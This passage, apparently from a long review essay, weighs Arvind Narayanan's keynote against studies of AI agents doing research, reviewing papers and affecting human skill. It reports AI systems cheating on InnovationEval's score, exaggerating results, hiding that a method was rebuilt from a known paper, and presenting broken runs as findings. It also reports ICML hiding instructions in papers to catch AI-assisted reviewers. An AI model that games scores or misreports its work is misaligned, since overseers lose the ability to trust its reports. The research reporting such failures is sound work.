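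In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved well there but badly in InnovationEval. A few runs can't establish why, but InnovationEval gave the model a score to raise, whereas a lucky score would have done little to impress Nguyen in the shadow evaluations.

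Owen and Bye also report on two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it in the write-up. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 did not match the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. The models therefore had trouble making a known idea work, as well as coming up with the idea themselves.

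SDPO is a demanding standard because it is a single success chosen after the fact. Most human attempts to invent a training method would probably fall short of it too. These models could not match a good human discovery on request, but that does not show that they are worse than a typical researcher.

### Choosing experiments on a set problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), another October study, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human experts at choosing experiments. Models and people worked on the same eight problems, such as selecting the data for training a model or protecting one against hostile prompts. A model or person acting as the "Researcher" described each experiment in words, and a separate agent, the "Coder", wrote the program and ran it. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences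 in programming skill could not affect the comparison.

Each attempt had 40 hours of processor time. The study recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. If the expert who made that attempt needed 20 hours to reach a given score and a model needed 10, the model counted as twice as efficient. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. TasteVal therefore compares AI alone with people who use AI for programming but not for advice, whereas Narayanan's claim about staying ahead concerns people who use AI for everything it can do.

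The 2.3 figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied enormously between problems. The figure also measures speed rather than the quality of the final result. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The newest models reach an expert's score much sooner than older ones did, but their final scores don't exceed it by a correspondingly larger margin.

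Claude Opus 4.8, the model whose papers Africa and Nguyen rejected, scored 0.84 on this scale (interval 0.45 to 1.78), about as efficient as the best human attempts. Since the same model did well in one study and badly in the other, the difference must come from the tasks or how they were judged, rather than from better models.

One possible explanation is that in TasteVal the Researcher saw a reliable score after each attempt, which researchers working on a new question rarely have. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had worked with the score throughout. Taken at face value, losing the score roughly halved a model's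 efficiency. That drop is substantial, but it seems too small to explain why a model that performs near expert level would write a paper that receives a strong reject.

The bigger difference is probably that TasteVal set the problem and decided what counted as progress. The alarm agent went wrong by replacing its question with an easier one, which a TasteVal Researcher can't do. A TasteVal Researcher also doesn't have to convince a sceptical reader, whereas weak evidence and unclear writing were among the main reasons for the rejections.

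TasteVal did find one of the same weaknesses. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see how much its results varied by chance. The strongest human experts began by measuring this variation and then ignored any improvement smaller than it.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having Claude Fable 5 sort 540 of the models' final solutions into four classes, from standard recipes to inventions with at least one component that does not exist in the literature. None of the models' solutions was an invention, but neither were any of the human experts'. Of the experts' solutions, 20% followed known recipes, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed a part. The problems can apparently be solved well by combining known parts skilfully, so the results don't show whether humans or models are better at inventing, and they don't clearly support Narayanan's view of machine creativity.

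Part of the agents' weakness may come from how people run them. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often predicted its results in advance and set rules for when to abandon an experiment. Those habits would have helped the alarm agent. Opus 5.0's efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the interval around that estimate includes zero. In the pilots for the shadow evaluations, Opus 4.8 also wrote much worse papers with its reasoning switched off.

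### Picking the question

Unlike these tests, two studies from November had AI decide what was worth studying. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave six language models the research literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models predicted the broad directions about as well as people did, but were much worse at predicting concrete approaches.

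This comes close to an experiment that could settle what remains of Narayanan's claim about creativity, but it has a serious flaw. It scores proposals by how well they match what people went on to do, so a dull but popular idea would score higher than a brilliant one that nobody had in 2026.

The other study, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), compared AI proposals in political science with the published work of a leading scholar. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. This matches the AI experiments, in which AI also did best once somebody had decided what to find out.

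### What the laboratories report

The companies have evidence that outsiders lack, because they can watch thousands of tasks inside real research projects. They also benefit from appearing close to automating AI research, and they choose which figures to publish.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, the day of the keynote, and announced that Sol, the largest version, had handled the post-training of Luna, a smaller one. Post-training is the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a useful assistant. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI researcher said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work, and that "the automated researcher is pretty close". Sol's work was impressive engineering, but somebody had already decided what to train and how to tell whether it had worked. Sol's instructions covered the training settings, the choice of processors, the launch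 scripts and how to verify the run.

OpenAI's more modest formal assessment, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), puts all three versions below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the 81-page document does not mention Sol's work on Luna. According to R&D World, METR also concluded that Sol does not make fully automated AI research possible.

In September, OpenAI reported that its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every day its human researchers worked. Fortune (2026) reported the figure as research output, but it measures only running time. The Rundown AI explains that OpenAI adds up the time its agents run and divides it into eight-hour days, so three agents that each spend eight hours on a hopeless idea count as three workdays.

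Researchers at OpenAI each ran more experiments as they used agents more. But they also had much more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI calls its current system, which handles well-defined tasks under human direction, a research "intern". It aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

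Its November figures show uneven progress. Udinmwen (2026) reports in TechRadar that agents had a 46% success rate, without human help, on research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. The inference failures don't fit a simple division between verifiable and open-ended work, because a computer can test whether inference software runs fast and gives the right output.

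These figures are consistent with the papers' rejection. If an agent has a 46% chance of completing each task, failures are independent and nobody corrects them, it will complete five tasks in a row about 2% of the time. A six-day project contains many more than five tasks. At OpenAI, a researcher can step in after each failure, and much of the agents' usefulness depends on that.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, cites Claude's rising success rate in open-ended coding sessions as a sign of progress towards self-improvement, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that a language model judged whether the sessions succeeded. A blog post, *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, describes another Anthropic measurement, which used real research sessions to compare the next step the AI proposed with the one the human researcher took. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the better step in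 50% of cases, and the stronger Claude Mythos did so in 60%.

Choosing a good next step is part of research judgement, and on this measure AI has caught up with the company's own staff. But the agents in the shadow evaluations also took many sensible single steps, such as repairing machines, adding checks and catching errors, on projects they should have abandoned. A test of single steps would miss that failure because, in such a test, the human researcher has already chosen a direction worth pursuing.

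### Whether faster AI development needs open-ended research

The results look less contradictory side by side:

| Evidence | What the AI had to do | Who or what judged it | Automatic score | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluations | Answer an open question and write a paper | Researchers who had studied the question | No | 2 out of 6 |
| InnovationEval | Invent a training method | A score, then human checks | Yes | 15% of a human method's gain |
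| TasteVal | Choose experiments on a set problem | A score | Yes | 2.3 times the experts' efficiency |
| OpenAI's November figures | Finish tasks of two to four hours | OpenAI | Depends on the task | 46% completed alone |

InnovationEval matters most for Narayanan's theory that AI is weak at research mainly because it lacks an automatic check. The models in this experiment had such a check and still failed. Perhaps each attempt was too slow and expensive for the kind of search that worked in mathematics. If so, more computing power would help, and the barrier would be lower than Narayanan suggests.

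It is also unclear how much these failures would slow a company down. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on steady improvement on known measures. AI as Normal Technology argues that even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts AI can do would have little effect if the other parts stayed slow.

That holds if the slow parts are half of the work, because research then only doubles in speed. If they are a tenth, research becomes about nine times as fast, which is a large speedup. The experiments show which parts AI does badly, but not how long those parts take.

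The slow parts evidently don't prevent all acceleration, since METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI. The agents in the shadow evaluations could not finish a good paper alone, but a researcher who already has a good question can use the agents' engineering skill and ignore their conclusions. A company can speed up a lot this way without automating research. A self-improvement loop without people would also require agents that can detect when they are answering the wrong question.

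A company could also try to make up for a model's poor judgement by having it make many attempts. An attempt at a TasteVal problem cost $282 on average with Claude Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, so one expert's attempt costs as much as 32 by the model. If each AI attempt at a harder question had only a 5% chance of producing something valuable, and the attempts were independent, there would be an 81% chance that at least one of 32 would succeed. Someone would still have to find the success among about 30 failures. If the failures came with write-ups like those in InnovationEval, which exaggerated the results and hid their origins, the expert would spend most of their time checking them.

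## The work the talk expects to remain: evaluation, direction and understanding

Narayanan expects more work like finding one good result among thirty bad ones. He told the audience that the one thing to remember from the talk was that effort shifts from building systems to evaluating them. Companies can train AI on tasks that a computer can check, including much of the work of building systems, so he expects people to spend more of their time judging what AI produces and deciding where the field should go.

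Narayanan said that each gain in capability creates new demand for evaluation, because language models are general-purpose. A law firm needs to know whether a new model overlooks clauses in contracts, and a newspaper needs to know whether it misquotes people. The results of one test are little help with the other. Narayanan's conclusion that this work does not scale is only partly true, because a firm that has collected 500 contracts with known answers can easily try every later model on them. Most of the effort goes into designing the test, and into designing another when it becomes too easy for newer models.

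He also said that the people who evaluate agents are starting to form a separate community from the people who build them. He sees the same shift in business, where people call a company's own tests of AI, or "evals", the new intellectual property. For example, two insurers can rent the same model, but only an insurer with a good test of how the model handles claims will know where to use it safely.

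### Rowing a boat and steering a ship

Narayanan compared AI research to a rowing boat, in which the people who move the boat also steer it. Engines later took over the physical work, but people kept working on ships in more specialised jobs. A modern ship may have dozens of roles concerned with where it should go and how to get there. Similarly, AI researchers used to evaluate their systems as part of building them, and Narayanan expects evaluation to become a larger and more separate part of the work.

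Narayanan also called thoughtful evaluation a form of alignment. It aligns the research community, rather than an AI system, by comparing where the field is going with where its members want it to go. Suppose researchers want AI that helps doctors make better diagnoses but rank models by medical exam scores. They will probably get models that are good at exams. If they ranked models by how well doctors diagnosed patients with the models' help, they would work on different problems, such as making errors easier to notice. Narayanan worries that without enough of this work, the field will become a "rudderless ship", powerful but without collective control over the AI it develops.

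But how well evaluation steers the field depends on who designs the tests. A company that designs a popular test can direct everyone's effort towards its own strengths, and the people affected by AI have little say in what researchers at a machine learning conference choose to measure.

### Changing what conferences reward

Narayanan suggested that perhaps half of the papers at a conference like ICML should be about evaluation, though he said he was "just throwing a number out there". He described this as orders of magnitude more than today, which would put the current share at half a per cent or less. The real share is probably higher, since researchers often publish new benchmarks. He also wanted ICML to have at least a dedicated track for evaluation, as NeurIPS does. With their own track, evaluation papers would no longer compete directly with papers reporting a higher score, but they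 could also become easier to ignore.

Narayanan thinks more benchmarks would not be enough. Benchmarks make papers easy to judge, because a method that beats the best previous score is probably a good one. But they encourage researchers to search "under streetlights", where progress is easy to measure. He recommended a position paper in which he had played a small role. It is almost certainly *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at the same conference and lists him last among twelve authors.

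The paper borrows the idea of exaptation from biology. In early mammals, bones that were once part of the jaw became part of the middle ear and helped them hear. Ideas can find new uses in a similar way. The mathematical core of backpropagation, the method used to train modern neural networks, first appeared in a 1970 master's thesis about numerical errors that did not mention neural networks. But an idea has to survive until someone finds the new use. Around 2000, neural networks did worse than a rival method on the benchmarks of the time, and most researchers moved away from them. Lotfi and colleagues argue that a field organised around benchmarks loses more of these ideas than it should.

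Nobody can count the ideas a field has lost, and every example in the paper is an idea that eventually succeeded. Lotfi and colleagues concede this and compare their case to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will turn out to be essential. The comparison is a good reason to protect some unfashionable research, but it doesn't help decide how much. A conference with limited space has to turn down papers with measurable results to make room for such work.

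Their more important argument is about what benchmarks can measure at all. Whether a photograph contains a bird does not depend on who evaluates the system, but people have to work out together the criteria for calling a system fair, safe or aligned. Some reasonable definitions of fairness, for example, are incompatible with each other.

Suppose a bank uses AI to flag loan applicants who will fail to repay. In group A, 50 of 100 applicants would fail to repay, and in group B, 20 of 100 would. In both groups the AI catches 80% of these people, and 80% of its flags are correct:

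| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail to repay | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Share of reliable borrowers wrongly flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The AI treats the groups equally by two measures, but reliable borrowers are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged if they are in group A. Unless the AI's predictions were perfect, the bank could equalize the rate of wrongful flags only by making the groups unequal on one of the other two measures. A benchmark can report all three figures, but people have to decide which matters most.

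Lotfi and colleagues propose that conferences score papers under several rules, such as one favouring novelty and another favouring benchmark results, and accept the best papers under each. They would choose partly at random among papers of nearly equal quality, and treat strong disagreement between reviewers as a possible sign of an important idea. They also want researchers to be able to cite excellent reviews as contributions, and note that ICML introduced gold and silver awards for good reviewers in 2026. Narayanan accepted that judging papers this way would take far more resources, and said the field was moving quickly in the opposite direction.

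### Peer review before and after AI

Human peer review was unreliable long before language models could write papers. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same 166 submissions. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 (26%), and each rejected about half of what the other accepted. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5% (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), so the real committees were closer to chance than to full agreement. In 2021, when NeurIPS had more than five times as many submissions as in 2014, it repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23%, and about half of the accepted papers would again have changed with another committee.

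Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later counted the papers' citations. They found that reviewers' scores correlated with citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at recognising poor papers but not good ones.

The number of papers has since become a problem of its own. Volunteer moderators check submissions to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew about 10% a year for the first eight years and about 40% a year for the next two. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

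On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out how researchers should use AI. Jones (2026) writes in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* that the cap has sharpened a wider debate about low-quality AI-assisted papers. The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so telescoper (2026), a cosmology blogger, expected large collaborations to avoid it by taking turns submitting.

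Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle behind the cap. Rejected papers count towards the limit, and nobody may have more than three active submissions at once. Avasthi accepts that the moderators have a hard problem but argues that human bandwidth now determines how much science enters the record. A person working with AI may move from one question to the next in days while still choosing the questions and judging the results.

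Both sides describe the situation Narayanan predicted, in which research has become easy to produce and the bottleneck is now judging it. But arXiv responded by rationing papers before finding a way to judge more of them, and Narayanan hopes for a different response.

Conferences have started testing AI in peer review. At ICLR 2025, another large AI conference, an AI system commented on more than 20,000 randomly selected human reviews, for example when a criticism was too vague to act on. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews. Researchers who compared the two versions without knowing which was which found the revised reviews more informative.

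The organisers of the 2026 conference of AAAI, an association of AI researchers, added a review labelled as AI-generated to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, but people still decided which papers to accept. In a survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones for technical accuracy and for suggestions about the research. This is good evidence that AI reviews are useful, but weaker evidence that AI would choose the right papers, because authors may value detailed technical comments even from a reviewer who misjudges a paper's importance.

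Some reviewers already use AI without permission. ICML 2026 had one set of rules that banned AI in reviewing and another that allowed limited use. The organisers hid instructions in the submitted papers that an AI system would follow but a human reader would miss. They then rejected nearly 500 papers submitted by reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but did.

### Why Narayanan calls automated review a trap

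Narayanan wants AI to handle the mundane parts of reviewing so people have more time for the parts that need judgement. The ICLR trial is close to this arrangement. He called full automation of peer review "a trap", because AI systems would then control the direction of progress.

The NeurIPS experiments are a problem for this argument. If luck decides half of the accepted papers, reviewers now have little control over the field's direction, and an AI reviewer could be more consistent. But consistency can be a disadvantage when a reviewer is wrong. Suppose 100 papers take an unfashionable approach, and half of all human committees dislike it. About 50 will be accepted, and people can find out whether the approach works. If one AI system reviews everything and dislikes the approach, none will be accepted. Other conferences may well use the same system, in which case resubmitting the papers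 there would not help.

Lotfi and colleagues similarly argue that human reviewers make the same mistakes when they all rely on the same shortcut, such as checking the benchmark score. A conference could reduce this risk by using several very different AI reviewers and having people read a random sample of the rejected papers. Narayanan's warning therefore applies most strongly to a single automated system whose decisions nobody checks.

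### Whether evaluation resists automation

Narayanan described evaluating AI agents as resistant to automation, but computers already do some kinds of evaluation. Software can check mathematical proofs that no person could read, such as Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and it has long tested other software. Computers took over this checking because the criteria were exact. Evaluation is harder to automate when a judge has to recognise good work without an exact rule.

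Epoch AI has studied such cases by trying to automate the work of its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch judged the work by the standards it expects of people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. They stress that a task with a score of 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would reject or revise such work from an employee.

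Someone has to check the experiments that AI models run. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, and a reader who saw only the report could have believed it. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that involved judgement.

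Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. That preference is good evidence for Narayanan's view, because a model that cannot recognise that a human version is better will also have trouble recognising when its own version needs more work.

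Stronger models will not necessarily fix this. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more so. The same problem may affect how models describe their research. Owen and Bye's report on whether AI can automate AI research is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

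However, bias towards one's own work is a reason to get another judge, which could be a different AI model. If three models are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% when they all make the same mistakes. Companies train their models on much of the same text, and sometimes on the output of other models, so their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. Tech Times also mentions "preference leakage", in which a judge favours a model that learned from the judge's own output or that of a related model.

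Other results, including the AAAI survey, suggest that AI can already do much of the judging. In the shadow evaluations, an AI reviewer raised many of the objections that human experts later made. AI seems better at finding faults than at deciding which faults matter or how good the work is overall. If so, AI will mostly take over finding faults while people continue to weigh them, at least for now.

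Epoch's tests also show how the work left to humans changes. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Someone has to check every result until a model is that reliable, but afterwards a company may check only a sample. Demand for human evaluation can therefore fall suddenly on one task while it grows on others. Narayanan plausibly expects new tasks to keep appearing as AI becomes more capable, but the evidence that evaluation is hard to automate comes from tests of models that companies replace every few months.

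### Choosing goals

Narayanan often uses "evaluation" for two different tasks, checking the quality of AI's work and deciding where AI should go. He told the audience that working out where the field should go, and which properties AI systems should have, was very resistant to automation. This could mean that AI would do it badly, or that people should do it themselves however well AI could do it.

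Only the first meaning depends on how good AI is. If an AI system became better than any reviewer at recognising errors, there would be little reason for people to keep checking for them. But the people who live with the results of research have a claim to choose its goals. A surgeon may know much better than a patient whether an operation will succeed, but the patient still decides whether to have it. Even if an AI system could accurately predict what would happen if researchers worked on companionship instead of medicine, people could still insist on choosing between them.

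Narayanan's case is stronger in this form because better models would not refute it. Lotfi and colleagues support it by distinguishing criteria that a task fixes from criteria that people construct. An AI system could show the bank how each definition of fairness would affect its customers, and even estimate which definition most people would prefer after thinking about it. But the customers or their representatives would not have made the decision unless they had discussed it themselves.

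The two kinds of work are hard to separate in practice. A funding agency might receive 10,000 proposals, ask AI to find the best 50 and let a committee choose ten of them. The committee makes the final choice, but AI has already rejected 99.5% of the possible directions. To keep real control, the committee would need to set the criteria and look at some of the proposals that AI rejected. An agency that uses AI to save time may be unwilling to do this extra work.

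People also can't set sensible goals without knowing what is possible. Narayanan expects deep technical knowledge to lose status compared with judgement, but someone who doesn't understand how a model works may not think of the right question to ask about it. Judgement and technical knowledge probably go together more than the comparison with rowing suggests, because a navigator doesn't need to row, while someone deciding what an AI system should do needs a fairly good idea of how such systems fail.

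### Why science needs human understanding

Drawing on an essay he had co-written, Narayanan argued that human understanding is central to why people do science, not "some friction to be automated away". He rejected the assumption, common in plans to "automate science", that science is a matter of solving problems and would therefore speed up if AI went straight from problem to solution.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came four months after the talk, illustrates this. Mathematicians now know the hypothesis is true, but the proof is far too long for anyone to read, so they have learned much less about why. A mathematician who wants to prove the same thing about a related function would like to know which steps depend on the original function and which would work for others. Someone can ask AI to try the new problem, but people can choose promising problems more easily when they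 understand the old ones.

Understanding is also useful when conditions change. Suppose AI discovers a drug that succeeds in a trial, but nobody knows why it works. Doctors can give it to patients like those in the trial, but it is harder for them to predict whether it is safe for children or alongside another medicine. Someone who knows the mechanism can often make a reasonable guess and design a test of it.

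Narayanan predicts new tools and jobs for people who specialise in working out what AI's solutions mean and explaining this to others. Some researchers already do similar work, such as those who simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Perhaps universities will one day employ people mainly to do this.

He may overestimate how many of these people science will need. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without a complete explanation of how they work, and patients have benefited enormously. A hospital or a company may not pay for an explanation when the result matters more to it than the reason. AI may also become good at explaining its own solutions. An explanation succeeds only if a person understands it, but that person could be a student rather than an interpreter.

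Narayanan could still be right that understanding is one of the purposes of science. People climb mountains even when a helicopter could take them to the top, and many mathematicians would keep studying proofs even if AI could prove everything. But if understanding is valuable mainly for its own sake, society has to decide how much of it to pay for, as it does with the arts.

### Who will do the work, and how many people it needs

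Many programmers dislike the future Narayanan describes. They say that reading an agent's code line by line is tedious, that they became programmers because they enjoy writing programs, and that colleagues who claim to check everything often don't. ICML caught reviewers using AI for a task they had promised to do themselves, which is some evidence for the last point. Tech Times warns of "rubber-stamp oversight", in which a person approves AI's judgements without really examining them.

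The objection is about human behaviour, so better evaluation methods would only partly answer it. An employer can make the work more bearable by giving reviewers fewer, more important decisions and enough time to make them. It can also plant known errors in the material to check whether reviewers are paying attention. But these measures cost money, and an employer whose competitors skip them may skip them too, so people may not do the work properly even when it is necessary.

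Important work does not always provide jobs, either. Much of the evaluation in science is unpaid, including peer review for conferences and moderation on arXiv. The flood of new papers has made this work more valuable without creating many paid positions. The right to choose goals has the same limitation, since people do not earn a living by voting.

The ship comparison offers little reassurance to anyone worried about employment. An Athenian warship had about 170 rowers in a crew of 200, while a modern container ship carries far more with a crew of around 20 to 25. Shipping did create many other jobs in ports, shipyards and offices, but that was because people wanted to move so many more goods, not because steering was difficult.

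The same is true of the jobs Narayanan expects. Suppose a field employs 100 people who spend 20% of their time on evaluation and the rest on building. If AI takes over all the building, evaluation has to grow fivefold to keep all 100 people busy. If it only doubles, evaluation will have gone from a fifth of the work to all of it, as he predicted, but there will be enough work for only 40 people. If they had spent 50% of their time on evaluation to begin with, doubling it would be enough to keep everyone busy.

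Narayanan did not give such numbers, so his prediction is a better guide to which skills will be useful than to how many people will have jobs. Whether evaluation grows fivefold depends partly on how much new AI-built work people want and on what they require others to check. For example, a regulator that makes hospitals test every medical AI system on their own patients creates evaluation jobs that the hospitals might not have created otherwise.

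## Keeping and building skills while using AI: his practice and the studies

People need to know a subject to judge AI's work on it, but they may never learn the subject if AI does the work. Narayanan spent the last few minutes of the keynote on how he handles this problem. He called his habits personal reflections and said everyone should choose their own path. This is one tenured professor's account, and he gave no measurements of how well the habits work.

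Narayanan spends about ten hours a week learning new subjects and trying new ways of working with AI. AI saves him time, and he tries to "reinvest" some of it in skills that complement AI instead of using it all to produce more. If he doesn't feel exhausted at the end of the day, he concludes that he has handed too much to AI and given up long-term growth for short-term productivity.

He also distinguishes between the floor, what AI can do on its own, and the ceiling, what a person can do with it. The floor rises whenever a company releases a better model, but the ceiling rises only if people learn enough to attempt projects that used to be out of reach. Narayanan told Lichtenberg in August 2026 that he had made roughly 50 learning apps for his two young children, one of them in 15 minutes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Princeton's 'AI Snake Oil' author says the real fear isn't thinking machines*).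 AI wrote the programs, but he already had a good idea of how to teach.

Even if AI lets people do better work, their own contribution may not stay valuable. Suppose AI alone scores 60 on some measure of quality and a person using it scores 80. If better models and more learning raise these scores to 85 and 90, the person's work has improved, but their contribution has fallen from 20 points to 5.

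Narayanan compared productivity, growth and control to the three legs of a stool. A researcher who cares only about productivity will delegate nearly everything and stop learning, while one who cares only about growth will do everything by hand and finish very little. Control means understanding what the AI is doing well enough to change it.

### Black boxes and the dependence spiral

Narayanan's first warning about control is to resist treating agents as black boxes. He said companies want people to type a request and let the agent do the work, which he considers very dangerous because people would gradually give up control. He told Lichtenberg that one possible result is "janitorial work", in which AI does most of the thinking and workers take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

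The second warning is about what he calls the dependence spiral. People are often most tempted to use AI for tasks they can't do themselves. They have trouble telling whether the result is any good, and if something breaks, they can only ask the AI to fix it. They also get no practice, so they lose whatever skill they had and need AI more next time. An expert can instead benefit from a "growth cycle" by checking the AI's work and using the time saved to work on harder problems. Narayanan therefore recommends mastering a task before using AI to speed it up.

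This advice is hard for students to follow. Narayanan said in the August interview that his own students at Princeton are "in a bind", because they need to become fluent with AI for their future jobs but may fail to learn the basics if they rely on it too much. He said teachers were often "clueless" about the right balance. He said he uses AI "to go deeper" rather than to work faster, but acknowledged that few people have the skills to do this.

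For example, suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a language model answers medical questions better than doctors, who average 66% on the same kind of question. The student writes 200 questions and words each one in five ways, which produces 1,000 answers. The student programs well but knows little statistics, and might divide the work like this:

| Task | Student's skill | Decision |
|---|---|---|
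| Write the program that sends the questions and saves the answers | High | Delegate it and read the code |
| Analyse the results | Low | Work through 20 questions by hand, then delegate the rest |
| Decide which answers count as correct | Moderate | Keep it, because it determines what the experiment measures |
| Make a web page to show the results | None | Delegate it, because mistakes are cheap and easy to see |

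If the student delegated the analysis immediately, the agent might treat all 1,000 answers as independent. With 70% of them correct, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 2.8 percentage points, and the model would seem clearly better than the doctors. But a model that answers one wording of a question correctly will usually get the other four right too. If the five answers always agreed, the experiment would have only 200 independent results and a margin of 6.4 points, too wide to show that the model is better. A student who had worked through 20 questions by hand would probably have noticed that the five answers tend to agree.

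The student breaks Narayanan's rule by never learning to make a web page. But nobody has time to master everything, and researchers have always relied on other people's expertise. A more practical rule would be to master the tasks where you need to be able to catch mistakes.

### Experiments with people who are learning

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin, researchers working with Anthropic, is the most direct test of the dependence spiral. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

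*The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a research review, includes an earlier and more encouraging trial from 2023, in which 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned Python. They completed more tasks with OpenAI's Codex, at the time a code-generating model, and did no worse when they later coded by hand. This may be because every learner had to practise modifying code without AI after each task.

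How people use AI also seems to matter. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who asked the assistant for explanations generally did much better on the quiz than those who had it write or debug everything. Participants chose how to use it, so the better learners may simply have asked more questions. Still, the result suggests that Narayanan's advice to master a task before using AI for it may be too strict, because AI can also help someone master it.

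But learners don't always do better with an AI system that tries to teach. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared three kinds of AI help for people learning to program. Learners who used an ordinary language model averaged 61.5 on a later test, and those whose model acted as a teacher averaged 49.8. Those who used the researchers' own system, which combines guidance with a place to write and run code, averaged 68.0. Scores varied widely within each group, and the comparison can't show how people would have done without AI. The study also found that a program can pass its tests even if its author hasn't learned the method. Of the ordinary-model group's programs that earned credit from the automatic tests, only 45% met the researchers' standard for mastery.

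People who do well with AI can therefore easily overestimate what they have learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask AI for help only in the second. They did better in that phase than they did alone in the third. In the third phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, about 11% fewer than the 3.86 solved by those who hadn't. Some of this gap may have existed from the start, since people who find puzzles hard have more reason to ask for help.

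These experiments are short, and cause and effect are harder to separate in longer studies. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a ten-week study of 32 undergraduates learning React, a tool for building websites, in which those who relied more on AI acquired less skill. But they may have relied more on AI because they were struggling. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews the wider evidence and treats it as settled that AI improves people's performance while they are using it. Experiments that also measure learning have at most about a thousand participants, while datasets on AI product use contain millions of observations but don't measure learning.

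Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied more people over a longer time, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website that can't enforce a ban on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Yao then checked which of them had reached two international contests that prohibit AI and supervise contestants in person. The results are consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds selecting people who use AI alongside practice over those who use it instead of practice. Nobody assigned the users to either group, so other differences between the groups could explain the pattern. Codeforces users are also unusually committed to programming, and most people at work never take a supervised test of what they can do without AI.

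### Whether experts keep their skills

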